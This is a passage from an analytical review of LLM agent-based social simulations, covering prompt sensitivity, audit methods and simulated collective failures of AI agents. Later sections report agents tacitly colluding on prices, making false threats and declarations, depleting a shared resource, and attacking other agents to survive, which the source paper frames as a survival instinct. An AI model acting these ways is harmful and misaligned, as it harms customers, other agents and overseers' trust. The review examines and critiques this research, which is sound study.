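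The team gave each agent its profile either as bullet points or as prose. The prose version also described the agent's opinion in words instead of a numerical code. With GPT-5.2, the agents took the same type of action in 99.7 percent of matched decisions, but they replied to or reposted the same author in only 55.1 percent. The low agreement on authors overstates the effect of the format, because two runs with identical profiles would also diverge by chance. The change in the network is better evidence. Over 30 pairs of runs, prose lowered GPT-5.2's assortativity by an average of 0.194 (95 percent confidence interval 0.167 to 0.220).

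Prose also lowered assortativity by 0.035 in Gemini 2.5 Flash but had no significant effect on it in Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a simpler measure, the share of interactions inside a group, prose caused a drop of 5.1 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and a rise of 7.2 points in DeepSeek, so whether prose weakens or strengthens the echo chamber depends on the model.

Some design choices had more consistent effects. Raising the chance that an agent is active in a given round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity in all four models, by about 0.07 to 0.11. Extending the agents' memory from two rounds to four increased assortativity in every model except GPT-5.2, and lengthening the feed from five posts to ten made little difference. In GPT-5.2, reformatting the profile changed assortativity almost three times as much as making the agents more active.

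### The audit card and its four verdicts

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers fill in a Social Simulation Audit Card for each claim they make. The researcher states the claim and lists the choices to vary. For each choice, the researcher decides whether it is context-relevant, meaning that it has a counterpart in human behavior or social theory. Before seeing any results, the researcher also sets a criterion for whether the claim has survived a change. The card ends in one of four verdicts:

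- *Robust*: the claim meets its criterion under every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough to judge.
- *Scope-limited*: the claim holds under only some of the context-relevant conditions.
- *Implementation-sensitive*: a choice that should not matter, such as the format of a persona, substantially changes the conclusion.
- *Inconclusive*: the tests were too narrow or too imprecise to judge.

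The team applied the card to its own simulations. It classified the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive because of the persona format. The team treated the moralized description as context-relevant, so the shift it caused limits where the claim holds but is not a fault in the simulation. The team classified the claim that the social media agents form an echo chamber as inconclusive because it had not defined how much clustering makes an echo chamber, a criterion the card asks for in advance.

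The verdict can depend on how a researcher classifies a choice. Ye and colleagues classify activity rate, memory length and feed size as irrelevant to the echo-chamber claim. But real people differ in how often they log in and how much they remember, so another researcher could reasonably call these choices relevant. Sensitivity to them would then narrow the claim's scope instead of counting against the implementation, as it does under the team's classification. Most papers will give only one classification of each choice, so the reasons for it matter as much as the verdict.

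### Small edits to an epidemic prompt

Some prompt edits are harmless. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) tests five edits in a simulated epidemic. Each day, ChatGPT receives a description of each of 100 townspeople, including their name, age, personality and health, along with the share of the town newly infected the day before. It then answers whether that person should stay home. Those who go out meet five others and may catch or spread the virus. The outcome is the share of people who go out at each level of new infections.

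| Edit to the prompt or the names | Effect on how many people go out |
|---|---|
| The person "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | None detected |
| The person "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" | About 10 percentage points fewer |
| The person goes to work despite having enough savings, instead of to earn a living | About 9 percentage points more |
| All 100 people have female names | None detected |
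| Everyone is named Jose or Maria | None detected |

The researchers had expected "learns" to make people more cautious, since it suggests fresh news. The program also sends the prompt every day, so the agents in effect hear about the virus for the first time each morning. The result for savings was the opposite of their prediction. They suggest the model infers that someone who works without needing the money must enjoy it. The edited sentence states both that the person has savings and that they go to work anyway, so it doesn't test the effect of savings alone.

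In every version, fewer people went out as infections rose, so the general pattern was robust, although the number of people going out was not. The evidence that some edits were harmless is weaker. Each version had only five runs, and the statistical test treated every day as a separate observation, although days in the same run are related. The researchers used ChatGPT, apparently a 2023 version, and tried only one pair of close synonyms. They acknowledge that more distant synonyms could still change the outcome.

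### Adding a rule as a sentence

To find out how much a rule's effect depends on its wording, a researcher has to try many wordings. *RePair*, a method that Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, does this as a form of rule variation, with sentences in place of procedures. It has four steps:

1. Build a baseline simulation without the rule and adjust it until the relevant actions occur and the outcome has room to move in both directions. Then fix it.
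2. Write the rule as one sentence, such as a family's preference for neighbors of its own kind, and predict whether it will raise or lower the outcome. Prepare other sentences that express the same attitude, held by the same person, toward the same thing.
3. Run the simulation with and without the sentence, keeping the model, the rest of the prompt and the starting conditions the same. Repeat this with other models and wordings, and average the differences.
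4. Read the record of what the agents did, to see whether the outcome changed in the way the theory proposes.

The first step shows that the setup can strongly affect the results before any rule is introduced. In a simulated city block, households allowed unlimited actions spent their time on conversation and routine, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs. When the team limited households to one action per turn, such decisions appeared in all six. The team also excluded models that failed its checks or produced outcomes with no room to change. Only four of twelve models passed for the city block, so the findings apply to models chosen for their responsiveness.

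Liu and colleagues tested 23 rules in four simulations. Twelve had the predicted effect, meaning that the whole 90 percent interval lay on the predicted side of zero. If no rule had any effect, about one in twenty would pass by chance, or roughly one of the 23.

In the city block, white households left at a rate of 5.8 percent per half-year and Black households at 3.4 percent. All four rules expected to widen this gap did. The largest increase, 4.3 percentage points, came from a sentence about not wanting to live beside families unlike one's own. Only one of the four rules expected to narrow the gap clearly did, a wish for children to grow up among different kinds of people. A rule about thinking better of new neighbors after getting to know them had almost no effect on the gap. Households with this rule also devoted fewer of their actions to neighbors, 34 percent compared with 43 percent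 without it.

### Wordings that pull in opposite directions

The most thorough test used 1,608 runs of a public-goods game, covering 268 combinations of model and wording. Four participants each receive 20 credits per period and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each credit contributed returns 0.4 credits to every member, so the group receives 1.6 in total and the contributor loses 0.6. Participants can then pay to punish one another. Without an added rule, participants contributed something in 84.8 percent of decisions.

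| Rule added to every participant's profile | Predicted effect | Change in share of decisions to contribute, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Give about what you expect others to give | Increase | +12.0 |
| Dislike ending up with less than others | Increase | +0.4 |
| Spend credits to make a point | Increase | −2.7 |
| Keep as many credits as possible | Decrease | −78.6 |
| You will not meet these people again | Decrease | −11.5 |

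The rule about ending up with less than others appears to have had no effect because half of its 26 wordings raised contributions and half lowered them. The team had checked that all 26 kept the same meaning. A participant who dislikes ending up with less could respond in more than one way. Contributing while others hold back leaves the participant with less than they have, which is a reason to keep one's credits, but punishing the others can also close the gap. A researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either an increase or a decrease in contributions.

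The effects of the rules also depended on where the sentence appeared in the profile. When it was near the start instead of at the end, the same rule lowered contributions by about 10 points, and the rule about matching others lost two-thirds of its effect. The rule about keeping as many credits as possible lowered contributions in every wording, and moving the sentence changed its effect by only 0.2 points.

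More runs make the average more precise but don't remove this dependence on wording. When Liu and colleagues redrew smaller samples from their data, eight combinations were always enough to identify the strongest rule. Even with 40 combinations, only 80 percent of samples matched the full data's conclusions about all five rules. The strongest rule was easy to identify because it was much stronger than the rest, so eight combinations may be far too few when rules are closer in strength.

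### Effects that arrive too early

Records of agents' actions matter most when the outcome moves as predicted, because it can do so for the wrong reason. One simulation tested whether cooperation spreads from person to person. Sixteen participants played the public-goods game, without punishment, at tables of four that changed every period. Between periods, they saw what the others at their last table had contributed. The contagion rule was the sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing."

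As predicted, the rule raised contributions by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. But in the first period, before anyone had seen what others contributed, participants with the rule already gave 7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 without it. Contagion can't explain this early difference, which is nearly as large as the whole effect. The sentence stating the rule may have made the model more inclined to cooperate. Contagion could still have played a part later, and testing this would require a run in which participants don't see the others' contributions.

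In two other simulations, added rules also changed behavior without a matching change in outcome. In group discussions, a rule about speaking one's mind increased the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run without making opinions detectably more extreme. In the game with punishment, a rule about spending credits to make a point added 15.6 acts of punishment per run, yet participants contributed slightly less often. Punishment kept contributions high in the human experiment that this simulation was based on. In the simulation without any added rule, 52 percent of punishment fell on participants who already gave at least the average at their table.

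Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simulations. A sentence stating a belief can change what language-model agents do, but that doesn't show whether the same belief would change what people do.

### Is the missing evidence human?

Robustness checks can't close that gap, because the results could agree across every wording and model and still be wrong about people. Larooij and Törnberg consider this gap the central problem of the field. They reviewed 35 studies that simulated human social behavior with interacting language-model agents, and 15 relied only on subjective checks. Usually a researcher or a paid rater judged whether the agents seemed believable, and in some studies a language model did.

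They also object that a simulation that produces a famous pattern may be repeating published findings instead of generating the pattern from interactions, since the model was probably trained on the scientific literature. They add that studies often compare the wrong thing with human data. To test a simulation of how a feed algorithm affects sharing, researchers should compare who shares what after seeing which posts, because comparing writing style reveals little.

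Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations fall between two established kinds of model. Schelling's model is useful because it is simple enough for us to see why it produces segregation, and a calibrated model is useful because it matches data. Language-model simulations are too complex to be useful in the first way and, so far, too poorly tested to be useful in the second. *RePair* weakens the objection about complexity, since it can trace some effects to a single sentence and show when the proposed explanation fails. The objection about testing still holds, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also describes methods for validating such simulations as being at an early stage.

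Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They list five problems: replies vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, aim to please the user, come from processes unlike human thought, and may fail in new situations. In one game, for example, a player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while the median human choice was 17. Anthis and colleagues think all five problems can be addressed through richer prompts, training on social science data, and repeated testing as models improve.

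The best evidence for these simulations comes from comparisons with real participants. In the largest comparison, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual results, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. Expert forecasts, where available, were about as good as the model's. In another study, a team interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model. The model predicted their survey answers 85 percent as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

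Anthis and colleagues argue that current simulations are good enough for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding false alarms. They also suggest using simulations for sensitivity analysis, trying many versions of a study cheaply to decide which to run with people. Larooij and Törnberg see a similar use for simulations in early theorizing and quick prototypes, so the two sides disagree less about how to use simulations now than about how soon they will support stronger claims.

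Both of those comparisons tested predictions about individuals answering questions alone, whereas agent-based models simulate agents responding to one another. Anthis and colleagues propose checking large simulations piece by piece, by testing individual components with people. This would catch an agent that behaves unlike a person, but it could miss an error that is small in each agent and grows through interaction. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the effect of changing from prose to a list grew from 7 points against fixed opponents to 36 between two agents. Catching such an error requires data on groups of people who interact, such as the human experiments on which Liu and colleagues modeled their games.

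## Do predicted collective failures of AI agents depend on assumed rules?

The lack of human data matters less when a simulation is about AI systems, because the simulation can run the same program that a company will deploy. But a predicted failure can still depend on the rules, prompts and settings that the modeler chose. Researchers have used simulations to predict that AI agents will overcharge customers, use up shared resources while misleading one another, settle on biased conventions, and kill other agents to stay alive. In each case, more than one set of rules can produce the failure, and researchers have run only some of the tests that would tell the rules apart.

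### Learning algorithms that charge high prices

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated a market in which Q-learning algorithms set the prices. Each algorithm estimated how much every price would earn, now and later, given the most recent prices. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. The algorithms could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

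Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used the same market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make:

```
                     exp((2 − p1) / 0.25)
share1 = ---------------------------------------------------
         exp((2 − p1) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p2) / 0.25) + 1

profit1 = 100 × share1 × (p1 − 1)
```

The last 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither seller. The formula gives these profits:

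| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price, where neither gains by changing its price alone | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a single owner of both firms would choose | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Seller 1 undercuts at 1.66 while seller 2 stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Undercutting gains seller 1 about 7 in that period, but a single period at the competitive price afterwards costs it about 11. The threat of a price war can therefore keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their algorithms had learned to make this threat. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over several periods.

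Algorithms that never learned to compete can also charge high prices. Suppose two sellers each choose between a high and a low price. They earn 3 each if both choose high and 1 each if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Both algorithms maximize only current-period profit, so threats of retaliation have no effect. Early on, both happened to try the low price at the same time, so each estimated its value at 1. Both then stopped experimenting and charged the high price. Each updates its estimate only for the price it charges, so its estimates stay at 3 for the high price and 1 for the low price, even though undercutting would earn 5.

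Now suppose each algorithm also calculates what the low price would have earned, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that figure every period. The estimate rises from 1 to 1.4, 1.76 and 2.08, and passes 3 in the seventh period. The algorithms then start to undercut.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes made this comparison with full learning algorithms. When the algorithms gave no weight to future profits, those that learned only from the price they had charged could end up close to monopoly prices, while those that also learned from the prices they hadn't charged priced competitively. The threat of a price war can't explain the high prices in that design, because the algorithms ignored the future. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov similarly found that Q-learning algorithms that had seemed to collude priced more competitively when they explored more thoroughly.

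These findings don't contradict Calvano and colleagues, whose forced price cut is a good test of whether an algorithm retaliates. In the example above, an algorithm that had merely failed to learn would lower its estimate for the high price from 3 to 2.7 after one forced cut by its rival, and keep charging that price. But the findings mean that a high price alone is not evidence of collusion.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Each of the 28 possible pairings ran for 10 million periods, and 25 ended near the competitive price. The clearest exception was two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favors prices it has rarely tried. On a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed), their price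 stayed near 0.93. UCB learns only from its own profits and does not use its rival's price, so deliberate retaliation probably did not keep the price high. More likely, the two copies tend to try the same prices at the same time and so learn little about undercutting.

The result also depends on how long the simulation runs. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices, compared with at most 10,000 for pairs that could work out what every price would have earned. A modeler who stopped after 2,000 periods could have mistaken slow learning for a lasting failure of competition.

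### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, each agent read the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written. The prompt told agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. It had two versions that differed in a few lines. The profit version repeated the goal and warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the sales version noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

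Both versions led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. The profit version led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits close to the maximum. Agents with the profit version already knew that a lower price sells more, as they said when asked. The results held with uneven demand, with different algorithms in the same market, and with the newer model GPT-5.2.

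To find out why, the team searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from the profit version. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the team restarted the runs at many points, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Prices rose substantially. Erasing the notes can't be the whole explanation, because inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices. The agents also answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods.

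The case for punishment is therefore stronger here than for many learning algorithms. The experiment shows that worrying about a price war can raise prices, but with so few sentences on the subject, it doesn't show how much of the original high price came from that worry.

Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on what the agents can see. In one setup, two agents each read the full history, including the rival's prices, and posted a single price every period. They kept prices high even when the cheaper seller got every customer. In another, two agents each used a summary of past results to choose the probability of charging each price on a list, and revised that choice every 25 periods. Their prices fell to nearly the lowest on the list.

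The team then changed one component at a time, starting from the high-price setup in the milder market. Asking for probabilities instead of one price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary had the largest effects. With a full history and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of the agents' written plans referred to the rival's reactions, compared with 3 to 6 percent when the agents saw only a summary and no rival prices. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

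A simple rule that does not model the rival's thinking reproduces much of the behavior of the agents that see a summary. It scores each price by its recent profit, subtracts a penalty for recent failures and another for every step above the agent's current favorite, and carries over much of the previous period's probabilities. Its final prices differed from the language model's by an average of 0.020 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. But the rule fails to explain the agents that see a full history and keep prices high, so the same kind of language model can follow quite different effective rules in the two setups.

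*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in agents' planning horizons also make it harder to keep prices high, because the more impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting. Given the profits in the table above, if one period of competitive prices follows an undercut, undercutting pays for any seller that values next period's profit at less than about 65 percent of this period's.

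### Exhausted resources and false declarations

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, simulated 20 agents run by GPT-5 mini on a network where each had about five neighbors. Each agent starts with 5 units of polluting industry, 10 of green industry and 5 of military force. It can build or convert units, and each turn it may attack one neighbor and take its industry. A shared biosphere loses one unit per turn for each unit of polluting industry, and one for each unit by which an agent's military force exceeds its green industry. The game lasts up to 40 turns, but everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. The prompt falsely leads agents to believe that green industry can restore the biosphere.

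If the 20 agents did nothing, the 100 units of polluting industry they start with would use up 4,000 units of biosphere over 40 turns. A biosphere of 2,000 units would be gone by turn 20, while one of 10,000 would still have 60 percent left at the end. When the team turned on every kind of communication, all runs that started with 2,000 units ended in extinction and all that started with 10,000 ended in coexistence. The runs with 10,000 units kept 73 percent of the biosphere, or 57 percent when agents could see how much was left. The starting stock largely determined whether agents survived, much as the land did in the Artificial Anasazi model. The drop from 73 to 57 percent contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that this information reduces depletion.

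The design can't show whether the agents were greedy or misinformed, the two explanations in the earlier shared-stock example, because every condition kept the false belief about restoring the biosphere. Telling the agents the truth in half of the runs would have separated the explanations.

The team also ran agents with fixed rules. Seven numbers set what such an agent builds, and three set how it chooses targets and how often it attacks. The team drew these numbers at random and kept the 1 percent of runs that best matched the language models' resource levels and attack rates. These runs matched some of the overall outcomes, but they did not reproduce how the language models' behavior changed with the prompt. Some changes to the prompt had large effects. For instance, letting agents announce their next attack cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40 to 7 percent. The fixed rules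 would have given a modeler no basis for predicting this drop.

The finding in the paper's title is about these declarations. The team counted a declaration as a lie if the agent's next action didn't match it. By this measure, 44 percent of declarations were lies when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65 percent when it allowed lying. Most of the lies were threats that the agent either didn't carry out or carried out against a different neighbor. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up at most about 2 percent of declarations.

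Some of these mismatches could be changes of plan. An agent might honestly announce that it will attack its weakest neighbor and, a turn later, attack whichever neighbor is weakest by then. If the weakest neighbor changes in four turns out of ten, the study's measure would count 40 percent of this agent's declarations as lies. The fixed-rule agents made no declarations, so they provide no baseline. The rise from 44 to 65 percent is better evidence of deception, because permission to lie doesn't by itself make the situation change faster. A cleaner test would have agents declare their plans immediately before acting, with no new information in between.

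### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group of language models comes to agree on a letter. In each interaction, two random agents from a population of 24 each choose a letter from a list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five interactions, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population. Each agent has about two interactions per round. With three of the four models tested, the whole population used the same letter by round 15.

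Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. When choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memories chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By its third interaction, the rate of choosing M, averaged over the eight most likely memories, had risen to 56.3 percent. In runs that started from full agreement on one letter, the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter.

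Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may be repeating what they have read. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models recognized it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is best, and many predicted that the players would converge. Agents that recall this research would behave like agents that develop a convention by themselves. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last word that matched, which favors agreement.

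Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) noted in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked answered as if it were playing against a single opponent. The models advised sticking with the first successful choice, which would stop a population from agreeing because different pairs would settle on different letters. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why small committed groups can overturn a convention that already works, or why the favored letter differs between models.

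The reply is most convincing on bias. Knowledge of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, so a rule learned from the research literature should treat the two letters alike. The Llama 3.1 agents treated them differently. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, they chose M 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, they chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time.

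The reply is less convincing on agreement itself. After one interaction, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 percent of the time. That rule could easily come from training data, and it explains much of why the population agrees. This matters if the simulation is meant to explain human conventions, but much less for predictions about AI agents, because the agents that companies deploy have the same training.

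### Measuring the rule directly

Researchers can measure a language model's rule because, unlike a person, it can be asked the same question thousands of times. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied models choosing between two words with a memory of five interactions, which allows only 1,365 possible memories. They recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then simulated populations from these probabilities without calling the model again. The results closely matched simulations that used the models directly.

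Interaction between agents sometimes strengthened a preference and sometimes created or reversed one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more settled on "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly identical tendencies, yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

A simplified model shows how a small asymmetry can decide the outcome. Suppose each agent remembers the words of two random partners. If they used the same word, the agent copies it. If they used different words, it chooses M with probability 0.55. When a share x of a large population uses M, the share in the next round is:

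```
x(next) = x² + 2·x·(1 − x)·0.55
        = x + 0.1·x·(1 − x)
```

Starting from an even split, the share reaches 73 percent after 10 rounds, 89 percent after 20 and over 99 percent after 50. In a small population, chance can tip the group toward Q before this slow drift takes effect. In the real results, the share of runs that settled on "African" likewise rose from 63 percent to 100 percent as the team enlarged a population of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African". A test on 24 agents can therefore understate the bias of a population of 10,000.

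A rule measured in the wrong context gives the wrong prediction. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked the small model Mistral 7B whether it would share a political post that some of the accounts it follows had shared. When 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, the model agreed at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, it agreed between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the fraction of accounts that had shared the post treats these cases alike, and it predicted the wrong tipping points for how far posts spread. A rule that also included the number of accounts closely predicted the results of full simulations with 1,000 agents.

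AI agents can also end up with similar names by copying each other, rather than through a habit shared by all instances of a model. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that AI agents had chosen on a wiki. Together, the names contained 4,128 parts, such as "Research" and "Scout", but only 256 of these were distinct. When about two in ten of the latest thirty names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it. A fixed habit would not make newcomers' choices follow recent names.

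### Agents that kill to survive

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a grid modeled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food. Agents use energy to move and die when they run out. In the harshest test, two neighboring agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no food. The team repeated this test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

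| Model | Trials with an attack, original prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but its averages and standard deviations fit six per condition. That would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the original prompt and one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time, by an exact test.

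GPT-4o attacked less when a sentence added to its prompt made the scenario a game, though that sentence changed nothing about energy or death. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the model has a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when it thought it was playing. But a model that simply continues the kind of story its prompt suggests would also attack less in a game.

The original prompt never instructs the agent to survive, but it suggests a survival story by stating that agents die without energy, describing how to "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and asking at every step for the agent's thoughts and feelings. The team found similar results with milder words for attacking, which rules out the word "kill" as the cause but not the rest of the prompt. A better test would vary the story and the stakes separately. One version could describe the same rules in neutral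 terms, with agents that leave the grid when their points run out. Another could keep the original wording but provide plenty of food. If attacks depend on the need for energy under both wordings, a survival motive becomes more plausible.

Other evidence in the study has simpler explanations too. Agents reproduced without being told to, mostly soon after reaching the 150 units of energy required. But the prompt listed "reproduce" as one of six available actions. An agent choosing at random would reproduce within about six steps of having enough energy, which would produce a similar cluster of reproductions soon after that point.

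In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure on the far side of a poison zone and warned that they would die soon after stepping into it. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100 to 33 percent. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse, because it couldn't bring the treasure back if it died. Telling agents that they would live long enough to finish the task would separate this motive from a desire to survive. The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always entered the poison.

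### Different causes need different remedies

A collective failure can come from badly motivated agents or from well-behaved agents that interact badly. Retraining the agents may fix the first problem but not the second. Each failure above has at least two possible causes, so a remedy may do nothing if it targets the wrong one.

| Failure | Possible cause and remedy | Rival cause and remedy |
|---|---|---|
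| High prices | Agents avoid price wars: hide rivals' prices | Algorithms have not learned to compete: give them more feedback |
| Exhausted resource | Agents want too much: enforce a limit | Agents believe the resource recovers: correct the belief |
| False declarations | Agents mean to mislead: publish their record | Plans change: let agents update their declarations |
| Biased convention | Each agent is biased: retrain the model | Bias grows through interaction: change how agents meet or what they remember |
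| Attacks | Agents value their own survival: retrain the model | The prompt reads like a survival story: rewrite the prompt |

Standard learning algorithms reached competitive prices faster when they could see a rival's price and so work out what every other price would have earned. For the language-model agents, seeing rivals' prices helped keep prices high. A rule requiring sellers to publish their prices could therefore help or harm competition, depending on what kind of program sets the prices.

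Mixing different agents might also reduce high prices, but the evidence is divided. Differences in patience should make collusion harder. However, Fish and colleagues found high prices even when firms used different algorithms. Bichler and colleagues found that in some pairings of different language-model setups, one agent set a high price and the other undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost.

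Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that arise between them. An auditor who checked a single Llama 3.1 agent for a preference between Q and M would find none. Reading an agent's instructions isn't enough either, because Bichler and colleagues lowered prices by hiding rivals' prices and summarizing the history. A system-level remedy changes the rules of interaction instead of the agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes public rules to govern language-model firms that collude by dividing up markets. Some such rules work whatever the agents' motives, as the enforced harvest limit did in the shared-stock example.

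### What a prediction of failure should report

A prediction of collective failure is hard to act on if it gives only the failure rate. It should also include:

- **The agents and what they see.** This means the model version, the full prompt, and the information and memory available to each agent. Hiding rivals' prices can change the outcome of a pricing simulation, so "GPT-4 agents collude" is too broad a claim.
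- **A baseline without the suspected behavior.** In the sustainability game, this could be a population that does nothing, and in the survival study, agents that choose actions at random.
- **At least one rival explanation and a test of it.** The test should change something on which the explanations disagree, such as the price of one seller or the truth of the agents' beliefs.
- **The scale of the simulation.** Population size, the network of contacts and the length of a run can each change the result. The report should also give the number of independent runs, because six trials can't support a precise attack rate.
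- **Results from another implementation.** *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), for example, used two implementations to check whether its measurements held in both.
- **The remedy tested, if any.** Researchers should test it against each cause that remains plausible and report any case in which it makes the failure worse.
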